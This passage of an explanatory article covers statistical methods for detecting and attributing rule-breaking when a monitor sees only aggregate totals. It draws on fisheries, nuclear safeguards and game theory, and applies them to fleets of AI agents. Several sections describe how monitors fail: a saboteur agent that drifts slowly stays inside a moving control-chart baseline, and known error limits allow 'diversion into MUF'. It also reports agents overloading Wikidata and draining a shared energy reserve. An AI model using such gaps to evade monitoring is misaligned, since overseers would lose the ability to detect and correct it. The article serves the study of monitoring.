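# Detecting rule-breaking agents when only aggregate outcomes are observable

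## The problem of seeing only the total

Many rules, such as fishing quotas, discharge permits on a river and usage limits on a shared computer, limit what each member of a group may take from a shared resource or put into it. Watching each member is expensive and sometimes impossible, so whoever enforces the rule can often measure only the combined effect: how many fish are left, how dirty the water is, or how heavily loaded the machine is. From that measurement they have to work out whether somebody broke the rule and, if so, who. Statisticians, economists, cryptographers and fisheries scientists have all worked on parts of this problem, mostly separately. The problem now arises again with AI systems that act on their own, in large numbers and on shared machines.

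The loco, a large edible sea snail, is the most valuable catch of the small-boat fishers who work the seabed off central Chile. Fishers may take it only inside areas that their unions manage under an approved annual catch limit. Chile has banned loco fishing everywhere else along the open coast since 1993, but patrols there are rare and anyone with a regional licence may take other species. To find out how well the ban was working, Andreu-Cazenave, Subida and Fernandez (2017), in *Exploitation rates of two benthic resources across management regimes in central Chile*, estimated death rates from the sizes of the snails, without observing fishers. Their method, catch curve analysis, uses size as a stand-in for age, so a faster drop in numbers among larger animals means a higher death rate. They measured the death rate without fishing on one kilometre of coast where nobody may fish at all. If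 everybody obeyed the ban, locos on the open coast should have died at about the same rate. Their death rate was 92% higher than in the no-fishing area and 42% higher than in the managed areas, where loco fishing is legal.

The comparison is good evidence of illegal fishing. It relies on a single no-take area, so anything naturally unusual about that kilometre would distort it, although earlier surveys had found the same kind of seabed inside and outside the area. But the measurements of about 1,900 snails from 19 open fishing grounds do not show whose boat took the missing ones.

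AI agents can pose the same problem as the fishers. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share an online service able to handle only so many requests in a given time. If too many assistants use it heavily, it slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous to one another. In the games that model this situation, each player learns only how many players held back in the previous round, not which ones. A company that gives its own AI agents a shared daily allowance of server capacity, and measures only their total use, is in much the same position as the fisheries service in Chile.

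In May 2026, automated traffic overloaded the Wikidata Query Service, which the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, runs to give the public access to a large database of facts. The overload lasted nearly four days, and at its peak half of all outside requests timed out. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) recounts that engineers could see the overload but not where it came from. They worked from a sample of one in every 128 requests, which missed a scraper, a program that copies data in bulk. Somebody found the scraper on the last day by reading the logs by hand. In October, Wikimedia announced that heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents was possibly tied to the disruption, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). It has not said whether those agents were the scraper in the logs. Finding a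 culprit was slow even though Wikimedia had records of individual requests, which a monitor that sees only totals would lack.

### Detection, attribution and prevention

An *agent* is any actor that the rule binds: a person, a firm, or an AI system acting on its own. Computer scientists use the word more narrowly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a computational process that receives observations from its environment and selects actions under a standing objective. Such a process is also an agent in the wider sense if a rule applies to it. The *rule* is a limit on each agent's own conduct. An agent that exceeds the limit is a *violator*, and every other agent is *innocent*. The *monitor* is whoever has the job of finding out which agents are violators.

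An *aggregate signal* is a measurement that depends on the combined actions of many agents, such as a total or a joint result. Examples are the death rate of locos and the load on a query service. *Detection* means concluding that at least one agent broke the rule, and *attribution* means concluding which ones did. The Chilean study is a case of detection without attribution.

A bad total can occur without any rule-breaking. Keyhole limpets on the same open coast died at about twice the rate of limpets in the no-take area, a bigger gap than for locos, but the likely explanation is legal fishing, because fishers may take limpets on the open coast. *Draining the Energy Commons* reports a clearer case, in which four AI agents drew electricity from a shared reserve that refilled at a limited rate. Each was told to keep its own supply going, none was told to preserve the reserve, and none could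 see what the others withdrew. When the group's demand exceeded the fastest rate at which the reserve could refill, the agents ran it down and so damaged their own later supply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues locate the failure in the path of the reserve over time, not in any single response. No agent had broken a rule, so a monitor who treated every depleted reserve as proof of cheating would have accused all four wrongly.

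The total may also be in doubt. Bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean come under an international quota, and the regulator's scientific committee believed that catches above quota had become negligible after 2007. Gagern, van den Bergh and Sumaila (2013), in *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean*, reconstructed the catch from customs records. They took the weight of tuna products that countries reported trading, converted it back to whole fish, subtracted the weight that fish gain in fattening pens, and compared the result with the quota. Their preferred estimate for 2008 to 2011 was 57% over quota, but the results ranged from 84% over to 11% under across 243 combinations of assumptions. Most of that spread came from the choice of which figure to believe when an exporting and an importing country reported different weights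 for the same trade. Gagern and colleagues argue that the excess disappears only under a string of implausible assumptions, and their point about the incentive to under-report is reasonable. Still, a monitor in this position would face a dispute over whether any violation occurred before it could ask whose boats were responsible.

Preventing violations is a third aim, and it may need neither detection nor attribution. A lock on a storeroom keeps out thieves even if nobody identifies them. With AI agents, developers can inspect an agent before it acts. Willis and colleagues have language models write their strategies as fixed programs, which a developer can read, test and reject before deployment. Another option is to limit how fast everyone can act, as Wikimedia's engineers did during the May outage before they knew where the traffic came from.

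Preventing rule-breaking without identifying the culprit also restricts innocent agents. Wikimedia's rate limits affected legitimate users, and the foundation later lifted the limits. Novaknown reports that an emergency block on the same service in January had turned away a user whose program made two requests an hour.

*Draining the Energy Commons* and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both draw on an older finding that groups can sustain shared resources through monitoring and graduated sanctions, which are penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. *Risks and Controls* adds enforceable quotas. A quota can sometimes be enforced automatically, for example by a valve that closes when an agent has had its share, but graduated sanctions require somebody to know who offended and how often they had done so before.

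### A running example

A small example with round numbers makes the problem precise. One hundred AI agents share a daily allowance of server capacity. The rule is that each may use 10 units a day on average. An honest agent's use varies around 10 from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 unit (the standard deviation being the usual measure of spread, so that most days fall between 8 and 12). The agents vary independently: a busy day for one makes a busy day for another neither more nor less likely. One agent breaks the rule and takes 20 units a day on average, with the same spread. Each evening the monitor receives a single number, the day's total. Writing $x_i$ for the use of agent $i$ on a given day, the monitor sees

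$$T = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{100}$$

and none of the separate $x_i$. If everyone is honest, $T$ averages 1,000. With the violator it averages 1,010, whichever of the hundred agents the violator happens to be.

Because the rule limits average use, an honest agent can use 11.5 units on some days, so a single day's figure just above 10 would not prove a violation even if the monitor could see it. A monitor with a meter on each agent would easily spot the violator, whose 20 units are ten standard deviations above the honest average. In the total, the same violation is an excess of one percent. Determining whether that excess stands out from the ordinary variation of a hundred agents requires a calculation of detection power, and the answer depends on how many days the monitor can wait.

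Some of these assumptions make the monitor's task easier than it would be in practice. Real agents rarely vary independently. A storm keeps the whole fleet in port, and a software release sends every AI agent in a company to the same server on the same morning. The monitor in the example also knows exactly how honest agents behave, whereas the researchers in Chile had to estimate that from one protected stretch of shore. However, the monitor doesn't know beforehand whether there are any violators, or how many, which makes its task harder.

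The story works equally well with boats in place of AI agents and kilograms of fish in place of units.

### Two kinds of error

Any test for violators will sometimes flag an innocent agent and sometimes miss a guilty one. Four rates describe how well it performs. To define them, suppose a monitor tests 1,000 agents, 100 of whom are violators.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 80 | 20 | 100 |
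| Innocent agents | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent agents that the test flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The *false negative rate* is the share of violators that the test misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Fisheries researchers often use the probability of detection instead. *Improving detectability of illegal fishing activities across supply chains* defines detectability as the probability that an enforcement action detects an illegal activity, so a detectability of 80% corresponds to a false negative rate of 20%.

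The *base rate* is the share of all agents that are violators, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged agents that are violators, here 80 out of 125, or 64%.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with one minus precision, the share of flagged agents that are innocent, and the two can differ widely. In the table, the test flags only 5% of innocent agents, yet 36% of the agents it flags are innocent. Both figures count the same 45 agents, but the first divides by all innocent agents and the second by all flagged agents. Precision depends on how common rule-breaking is as well as on the test, which matters a great deal when a flag leads to an accusation.

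A detection test classifies groups rather than individual agents, so its error rates apply to groups. In the running example, the hundred agents form one group, and the false positive rate of a daily alarm is the share of violation-free days on which it goes off. Even if this rate is low, the error rate in identifying individual violators afterwards may be high.

In practice, monitors can seldom fill in such a table, because somebody would have to know whether each agent broke the rules. Illegal catch, for example, is "rarely, if ever, known", according to *Estimating illegal fishing from enforcement officers*, and researchers estimate it from catch and trade figures or other evidence. A monitor therefore usually has to calculate error rates from a model of how honest agents behave, and the rates are only as accurate as the model.

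### What else the monitor may know

Few monitors have the total and literally nothing else. How far they can get depends heavily on the extras.

An *activity record* logs which agents were active when or where, but not what each one did. In the running example, it would be a daily list of the agents that were switched on. The tracking signals that many vessels broadcast are close to an activity record, since they give a boat's position but not its catch. Gaps in such a record can also be informative. According to *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, intentional disabling of the signal has been useful for detecting illegal fishing and charging the vessels involved.

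An activity record is of little use if agents can appear in it under false names or no name. Programs that send requests to Wikimedia's servers are supposed to attach a label identifying themselves. When traffic carries no usable label, engineers can do little except impose a broad block, which is how the user making two requests an hour lost access.

A monitor may also have totals for parts of the group. A *pool* is a subset of agents whose joint outcome the monitor measures. If the hundred agents run on ten servers, ten to a server, and each server has its own meter, the monitor gets ten totals a day instead of one. It matters whether the monitor can choose the pools and rearrange them from day to day or has to use fixed ones, and whether it knows who is in each. The Chilean researchers sampled each fishing ground separately, but a ground is not a pool of known fishers. A licence for the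 open coast covers a region hundreds of kilometres long, so its holder can fish one ground today and another next week.

Finally, the monitor may know about past behaviour, such as what each agent normally used before the meters became coarser, or that two of the hundred have broken the rule before. *Improving detectability of illegal fishing activities across supply chains* points out that illegal activities and their detection are both concentrated in particular places and times. This gives enforcers a reason to look harder in some places than in others, but it also means that records of past detections partly reflect where enforcers were already looking. Such information should change how suspicious the monitor is of an agent at the outset, but it is not evidence of what that agent did today.

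In the simplest version of the running example, the monitor knows the rule, the number of agents and how honest use varies, and each day it sees only the whole group's total. It has no activity record, no totals for smaller pools of agents and no history.

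## Detecting that someone broke the rule

A monitor who sees only a total can test the hypothesis that everyone obeyed the rule. The monitor works out how the total would vary if that were true, picks a threshold that it would seldom exceed, and raises an alarm when the actual total exceeds that threshold. This procedure uses no data on individual agents, so it applies to the load on a server as well as to the concentration of a banned gas in the air.

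In the running example, a hundred honest agents together use 1,000 units a day on average. Their independent variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{100} \times 1 = 10$ units, not 100. The lone violator adds 10 units on average, which is one standard deviation.

Suppose the monitor accepts a false positive rate of 5%. If the total is normally distributed, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average, or about 1,016 units. With the violator active, the total averages 1,010 units, so it crosses the threshold only when chance adds about six units or more, which happens on about 26% of days.

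Waiting makes a violation much easier to detect. The average of 30 daily totals has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{30}$, or about 1.8 units, so the threshold drops to 1,003 and the violator's 10 units amount to 5.5 standard deviations. A test on the 30-day average misses the violator less than once in 10,000 attempts. If the monitor accepts a 5% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate, 11 days are enough. But the total averages 1,010 whichever agent is guilty, so more days of data can't identify the violator.

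### One violator in a growing crowd

For $N$ agents, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a violator who takes $\delta$ units too many, the excess in an $n$-day average, measured in standard deviations, is

$$d = \frac{\delta \sqrt{n}}{\sigma \sqrt{N}}$$

Holding both error rates to 5% requires $d$ to be about 3.3, so the number of days needed grows in proportion to the number of agents. In the table, the violator's excess stays at 10 units and only the size of the group changes.

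| Agents | Standard deviation of the total | Excess in standard deviations | Chance of detection in one day | Days needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 94% | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 26% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.32 | 9% | 109 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 6% | 1,083 |

With 10,000 agents, the alarm goes off on 6% of days with a violator and 5% of days without one, so a single day's result provides almost no evidence of whether someone broke the rule. Detecting a violator reliably would take three years.

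Widespread violation is much easier to detect. If 1% of the 10,000 agents each take 10 units too many, they add 1,000 units to the total, or ten standard deviations, and one day of data is plenty to detect it. But this depends heavily on the agents varying independently. If the correlation between any two agents' use is just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total rises from 100 to about 1,005, and the same 1,000 units are only about one standard deviation.

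### Testing every day

A monitor who runs the one-day test every evening will get about 18 false alarms a year. The 30-day average is more reliable but slow, and if the violation begins on day 25, the 24 days of compliance before it dilute the evidence. The monitor needs a test that can run indefinitely and respond soon after a violation begins.

The standard tool is the *cumulative sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score $S$ that starts at zero. Each evening the monitor updates it:

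$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{T_t - 1000}{10} - 0.5\right)$$

The fraction is the day's excess in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5, half the shift the monitor is looking for, means the score tends to fall when everyone is honest and rise when somebody takes 10 units too many. Because the score can't go below zero, a long honest period can't offset a later violation. Totals of 1,012, 1,003 and 1,015 on the first three evenings would give scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 1.5. None of those totals would set off the one-day test, but the score combines the evidence from all three days.

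The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. With a limit of 4, an honest group sets off a false alarm about once in 340 days, and the test detects the violator after about 8 days on average. With a limit of 5, false alarms come about once in 930 days and detection takes about 10 days. The higher limit is worth the two extra days of delay because it cuts false alarms by almost two thirds. The one-day test, with its threshold raised to give one false alarm in 930 days, would take about 52 days to detect the violator.

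*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) compares four tests on simulated uranium shipments by plotting the average detection delay against the probability of an alarm before any diversion has happened. Only a cumulative sum test that combined two kinds of data detected the diversion with a reasonable delay.

### When the baseline is slightly wrong

All these calculations assume that the monitor knows exactly how much honest agents use. Suppose the true honest average is 10.2 units a day instead of 10, perhaps because a software update made every agent's work slightly heavier. A monitor with a meter on each agent could ignore this 2% error. But the error has the same sign for all hundred agents, so instead of cancelling, it adds up to 20 units in the total, twice as much as the violation adds.

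The one-day test now gives a false alarm on 64% of days when nobody has broken the rule, and the 30-day average gives one almost every time. If the true honest average is 9.8, the error hides the violator instead, because the total then averages about 990, which is less than the monitor expects from an entirely honest group. Averaging over more days makes an alarm even less likely.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes *random error*, which varies from one measurement to the next, from *systematic error*, which stays the same throughout a series of measurements. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error.

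A monitor could raise the threshold to allow for uncertainty in the honest average, treating it as known only to within a standard deviation of 0.2 units per agent. This brings the false positive rate back to 5%, but the chance of detecting the violator is then 12% after one day and never exceeds 13%. Detection is harder in larger groups because the total error from misestimating the average grows in proportion to the number of agents, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Among 10,000 agents, an error of 0.2 units per agent is as large as the excess from 200 violators.

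The baseline can be estimated from the group's own recent totals, but the estimate will include the violation if the violator was already active. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows that a regularly updated baseline can also hide a violation that grows slowly. The researchers simulated five AI agents that exchanged answers to questions, some of which had correct answers that changed over time. They summarised the group's state in one number per step and raised an alarm when it left its normal range. When they fixed that range from an early period, the agents' legitimate learning caused repeated false alarms. When they recalculated it from the latest 200 steps, those false alarms mostly stopped, and the method still detected a saboteur that switched to bad answers within ten steps. But when the saboteur took 800 steps to reach the same rate of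 bad answers, the normal range shifted with it and the group's number stayed mostly inside.

The same thing would happen in the running example if the monitor compared each day's total with the average of the previous 30 days and the violator raised its use by 0.1 units a day. After 100 days the violator would be taking 20 units a day, but the total would never have averaged more than about 1.6 units above the moving baseline. Helm and colleagues point out that a cumulative sum test with a moving baseline has the same weakness.

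They conjecture that no monitoring procedure can both tolerate legitimate change and detect every slow violator. This is plausible if the monitor has only the group's own history. Comparing the group with a separate one known to be honest can partly overcome this limit, because legitimate changes may affect both groups alike while the violation affects only one. In the Chilean loco study, the no-take kilometre of coast served as the comparison group.

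### Private die rolls

When people report rolls of a fair die, the baseline for honest reports is known and doesn't have to be estimated. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) used this to measure lying among students in Zurich. Each participant rolled a die in private, with the experimenters out of the room, and typed in the result. A roll of one to five paid that number of Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. Only the first roll counted, but participants were invited to roll again as often as they liked to check that the die was fair. A die left on the desk therefore would not have exposed a liar.

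If all 389 first-time participants in the basic version had been honest, each payoff would have come up about 16.7% of the time. But 35.0% of them claimed five francs, 27.2% claimed four, and only 6.4% reported the six that paid nothing. The excess of five-franc claims alone is nearly ten standard deviations, so there is no serious doubt that people lied. However, about 65 participants should have rolled a five, so accusing all 136 who claimed one would have been wrong nearly half the time.

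Even estimating the number of liars requires assumptions about how people lie. If nobody lies to their own disadvantage, everyone who reported a six actually rolled a six. These people made up 6.4% of participants, and multiplying that by six gives an upper limit of 39% for the share who would be honest whatever they rolled. By similar reasoning, at most 22% would claim five francs whatever they rolled. The surplus of four-franc claims comes from people who lied but stopped short of the maximum, perhaps to look less suspicious. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016) accept in *Preferences for Truth-telling* that, without further assumptions, experiments of this type cannot show how many people lied or by how much.

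The experiments do show how much money people gained compared with an honest group. Abeler and colleagues pooled 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries and put the results on a scale where 0 is the average of an honest group and 1 means everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The Zurich figures come to about 0.41 on the same scale.

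In a new experiment, the researchers had a computer make the random draw, which let them see afterwards who had lied. Participants exaggerated significantly less than when the draw was private, even though a double-blind procedure was meant to remove any fear of consequences. A monitor limited to totals may therefore face more violations and have less evidence about each.

### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors also test for violations without observing them, but their baseline depends on measurements. Where a facility handles countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, any discrepancy in the books calls for an investigation. Plants that process material in bulk, as liquids or powders, always have some discrepancy because no measurement is exact. The IAEA calls it *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

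$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

Here $PB$ is the stock at the start of the period, $X$ is what came in, $Y$ is what went out and $PE$ is the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 50, ships 60 and then measures 89 in stock, its MUF is 1 kg.

To judge whether a MUF is suspicious, inspectors combine the errors of all the measurements behind it into a standard deviation, $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$. They typically treat values within two or three standard deviations of zero as consistent with no loss. The false alarm probability is usually small, around 1%, because somebody has to investigate every alarm.

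Losses are hard to detect when $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ is large relative to them. The agency expects $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ to be about 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. It wants to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. At a plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, 8 kg is one standard deviation, as in the case of the lone violator among a hundred agents. An alarm set at three standard deviations would detect that loss only about 2% of the time. A state that knows the error limits can exploit them, and the agency lists "diversion into MUF" among the known methods of concealment.

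Other totals have the same problem. A working reactor emits antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, at a rate that depends on the fuel inside. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) presents a test that counts them from outside the core and can detect a net loss of 73 kg of plutonium within 90 days, with 95% probability and a 5% false positive rate. That loss is about nine times the agency's 8 kg.

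More frequent stocktaking can reduce the chance of detecting gradual losses. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), the manual for nuclear accounting software from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recounts Avenhaus and Jaech's result that a single balance over a fixed period gives the best chance of detection if someone removes material bit by bit during that period, in a pattern the inspector does not know. In the running example, thirty separate daily tests with a combined false positive rate of 5% detect the violator about 56% of the time, whereas one test on the 30-day average almost always does. However, an inspector rarely knows when a loss will begin or whether it will be sudden, so a common choice is to take frequent balances and apply Page's cumulative sum test to the series.

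Avenhaus and Jaech's result also applies to space. Dividing a plant into smaller areas, each with its own balance, does not improve the chance of detecting a loss spread across several of them, and can reduce it. International safeguards do not aim to identify who is responsible for a diversion, but an inspector who wants to know even which part of the plant lost the material needs the smaller balances, and may have to accept a lower chance of detecting the loss.

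## When a total can reveal who did it

In the running example, 11 days of totals are enough to show that somebody is breaking the rule, but no number of days would show who. Three features of the example together cause this:

- The signal depends only on the sum of what the agents use.
- Any agent could have committed the same violation.
- The monitor knows nothing else that sets one agent apart from another.

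Suppose the monitor is sure that exactly one agent is guilty, and let $p_i$ be the probability it gives to agent $i$ before seeing any totals. Let $L$ be the probability of the observed totals if agent $i$ is the violator. Ten extra units shift the total in the same way whoever takes them, so $L$ is the same for all hundred agents. By Bayes' rule, the probability that agent $i$ is guilty, given the totals, is

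$$\frac{p_i L}{p_1 L + p_2 L + \dots + p_{100} L} = p_i$$

because $L$ cancels and the $p_i$ add up to one. An agent that was 1% likely to be the violator at the start is still 1% likely after ten years of data. A cleverer statistical method would not help, since the totals contain no information about which agent it was.

### Breaking the symmetry

A second measurement can help if its ratio to the first differs for each agent. Suppose the monitor also measures the group's total electricity use, and one unit of server use takes 0.01 units of electricity for agent 1, 0.02 for agent 2, and so on up to 1 for agent 100. Dividing the excess electricity by the excess server use gives a ratio that identifies the violator. If the group uses 10 units too much server capacity and 3.7 units too much electricity, the ratio is 0.37, so the violator is agent 37.

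With noisy data, the time needed to identify the violator depends on which agents the monitor has to tell apart. Even if the monitor knows that the violator takes exactly 10 extra units, and accepts 5% error rates, it needs one day to tell agent 1 from agent 100 but about 25 years to tell agent 37 from agent 38. Violations by agents 37 and 38 differ by only 0.1 units of electricity a day, and honest variation in the electricity reading is about 29 times as large, even after the monitor uses the server total to explain part of it. These violations are identifiable, because enough data would separate them, but collecting that data would take too long to be practical.

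The monitor can also narrow down who broke the rule if some agents could not have committed the violation. Suppose 90 of the agents run on hardware that caps them at 15 units a day, so none of them can exceed the rule by more than 5. If the 30-day average is 10 units too high and there is exactly one violator, the chance that it is one of the ten uncapped agents rises from 10% to about 83%. More data would bring that close to 100%. But the monitor still can't tell the ten uncapped agents apart, so the probability for each of them can't rise above 10%. The monitor could also be wrong that there is only one violator, since two capped agents taking 5 extra units each would produce the same excess.

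If one agent has broken the rule before, the monitor might reasonably start out considering that agent ten times as likely to be guilty as any other. That would put the agent's probability of guilt at about 9%, and years of further totals would not change it.

Differences in honest behaviour don't necessarily help identify the rule-breaker either. An agent with a heavy workload may be allowed 30 units a day while the others are allowed 10. If it takes 10 units more than it should, the total rises by 10, just as it would if any other agent took 10 extra units.

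### Two partners and one result

Economists faced the same problem when they studied how people sustain cooperation in repeated dealings. Partners can punish a cheater later only if they can tell who cheated. In 1994 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin published conditions under which very patient players can cooperate even though they see only a noisy public signal of what everyone did. Their central condition is that deviations by different players must produce different distributions of signals.

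Suppose two partners, A and B, do one project after another. Each can work or shirk, and outsiders see only the result. A bad result is either late or faulty. A's shirking tends to make projects late, and B's tends to make them faulty.

| | Good | Late | Faulty | Late or faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Only A shirks | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Only B shirks | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

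A monitor who records only whether each project went well sees a 50% success rate whichever partner is shirking. The monitor can detect the shirking but can't identify the shirker better than chance. A monitor who also records how projects fail, still without measuring either partner separately, can blame A if more projects are late than faulty, and B if more are faulty than late. If one partner always shirks, this rule picks the wrong one only about 2% of the time after 20 projects.

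The condition has to cover mixtures of choices as well as single choices, because one partner shirking some of the time can produce the same results as the other shirking all the time. Suppose the monitor records only good or bad results, and the success rate falls from 80% to 50% when A always shirks but to 20% when B does. If B shirks on a random half of the projects, the success rate is also 50%.

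Economists check this with the *rank* of a table of probabilities, which is the number of rows left after removing every row that is a weighted sum of the others. The table has a row for each choice a partner could make while the other partner works: A works, A shirks, B works, B shirks. Its columns are the possible results. The "A works" and "B works" rows are identical, because in both cases both partners are working, so the rank can be at most three. If A has $k_A$ choices and B has $k_B$, the condition, called *pairwise full rank*, is

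$$\text{rank} = k_A + k_B - 1$$

With three possible results, the rank in the example is three and the condition holds. With only good and bad results, the table has two columns, so the rank can't exceed two and the condition fails whatever the probabilities are. Jonathan Levin's *Repeated Games II* (2006) lists a separate condition for detection, that the rows for a player's own choices must be independent of one another. Levin considers even this quite strong, since it requires at least as many possible results as the player has choices.

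A weaker condition, *pairwise identifiability*, is sometimes enough. It allows some of A's choices to look like each other, provided that A's deviations don't look like B's. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, note that the weaker condition can hold with fewer possible signals. Both conditions concern only whether the signals differ at all, and a large group may need much more information to sustain cooperation.

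The partners themselves lose money when nobody can tell them apart. In a version of the game from Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, each partner earns 2 per project if both work, and a partner who shirks while the other works earns 3. If the partners see only good or bad results, they have to deter shirking by both working less after some of the bad ones. But 20% of projects go badly even when both partners work, so they sometimes punish themselves for nothing. If both always follow the same strategy, Wolitzky's formula puts the most that each can earn on average at

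$$2 - \frac{1 - 0.8}{0.8 - 0.5} \approx 1.33$$

and greater patience does not raise it. If they can see how a project failed, A can pay B about 3.33 after each late project and B can pay A the same after each faulty one. Shirking raises a partner's expected payments by 1, which cancels the gain from it. When both work, the payments balance out on average and each partner keeps the full 2. The partners can't do this with only good and bad results, because if A paid B after every bad result, B would have a reason to cause them.

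This assumes that everyone knows the probabilities in the table. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that partners may know that effort helps without knowing by how much. If 40% of projects are late and only 50% are good because of an unreliable supplier, even when both partners work, the results look exactly as if A were shirking. A monitor who doesn't know about the supplier will blame A. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's strongest result therefore also requires, roughly, that the signals reveal which set of probabilities applies, even if one player is deviating.

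### How many outputs a team needs

One total is too little to attribute a violation among a hundred interchangeable agents, but a hundred separate meters may be more than the monitor needs. Battaglini, in *Joint Production in Teams*, studies a related question about a team whose members' efforts are hidden. The team wants a pay rule that gets everyone to make the efficient effort and shares out exactly what the team earns. The rule must also respect limited liability, meaning that it can't impose unlimited losses on a member. Suppose the team has $n$ members, member $i$ makes $a_i$ separate hidden choices, and $m$ different outputs are visible. Apart from special coincidences, such a rule exists if and only if

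$$\frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n - 1} < m$$

For a hundred members with one hidden choice each, the left side is 100/99, or about 1.01, so the team needs two outputs. If each member makes five hidden choices, the left side is about 5.05 and the team needs six. The number of outputs needed depends on how many choices each member can hide and hardly at all on the size of the team, though a team of two with one hidden choice each needs three outputs, one more than a team of a hundred.

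A geometric argument that ignores noise explains this. A member who changes one hidden choice moves the team's result along a curve. With a single output, everyone's curve lies on the same line, so anyone could have caused a given shortfall. With two outputs, the curves lie in a plane, where two of them may cross, and either member could have caused a result at the crossing point. But in a team of a hundred, the curves will almost never all pass through the same point, so at least one member can be cleared, and the pay rule can reward that member with money taken from the others. In a team of two, a result where the curves cross leaves both members under suspicion. A third output usually prevents this because two curves in three-dimensional space usually don't meet.

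Clearing one innocent member achieves much less than identifying who broke the rules. It may be enough to design a good pay rule, but it can leave many members under suspicion. The electricity example also shows that two outputs can be enough in principle to tell agents apart, but separating similar agents can still take decades when the data are noisy.

### Individual moves and a collective target

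When a rule concerns a joint result, it can be hard to tell who broke it, even for an observer who sees every move and knows who made it. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who take turns reporting coin tosses. Both are supposed to toss fair coins, but either could make up the results. If the long-run share of heads is not half, the observer can check each player's share separately.

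In the harder version, each head moves a marker one step right and each tail moves it one step left. With fair coins, the marker is certain to keep returning to its starting point. Suppose it eventually moves to the right of the start and never comes back. Counting heads may not expose the culprit, because if Bob is cheating, he can report heads after Alice has tossed several tails and tails after she has tossed several heads. Over time he reports about as many heads as tails, yet the marker never returns to the start.

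Alon and colleagues showed how to catch Bob using the square of the marker's distance from the start. If the marker is 5 steps away, a fair toss takes it to 6 or 4, so the squared distance changes from 25 to either 36 or 16, which average 26. A fair toss adds one to the squared distance on average, wherever the marker is. But Bob can only hide his preference for heads by keeping the marker fairly close to the start, so his moves have to offset the growth from Alice's fair tosses. In their full method, they first check whether either player leans too far towards heads. If neither does, they blame the player whose moves hold the squared distance down.

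They call a rule of this type a *blame function*: for every sequence of moves that misses the target, it names one player as the deviator. Their main theorem covers any number of players and any target that honest players would almost always reach. If $n$ honest players miss the target with a probability below $\varepsilon$, there is a blame function with the following guarantee. Whichever single player deviates, and however they do it, the probability that the group misses the target and the function blames an innocent player is at most

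$$2\sqrt{(n-1)\varepsilon}$$

For 100 players and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is about 0.2. If honest players would miss the target only once in a million attempts, it falls to about 0.02. If they would miss it once in a hundred, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. For large groups, repeatedly splitting the suspects in half and working out which half contains the deviator improves the bound, lowering the 0.2 to about 0.14.

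The 0.2 refers to the chance of a false accusation across all attempts, not the share of accusations that are false. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each pick 0 or 1, and each is supposed to pick 1 only 1% of the time. They miss the target if both pick 1, which honest players do once in 10,000 attempts. If Bob cheats by always picking 1, they miss it whenever Alice picks 1, or 1% of the time. The observer then sees two ones, as if Alice had cheated and Bob had been honest. A blame function has to name the same player in both cases. If it names Alice, every accusation it makes while Bob is cheating is false. It still satisfies the theorem, because those accusations come only 1% of the time. The guarantee is therefore much more useful when the deviator makes the group fail often.

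The theorem shows that a good blame function exists but gives no efficient way to find one. A computer could in principle calculate one for a game of fixed length, but the calculation grows double exponentially with the number of rounds, so this is practical only for very short games. The theorem also assumes that only one player deviates, and if several do, the observer may be unable to identify them all. The observer also has to know who made each move. If each player tosses a coin once per round and the observer sees only how far the marker moved, the observer can tell when one player reported heads and the other tails, but not which player reported which.

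### Agents that watch one another

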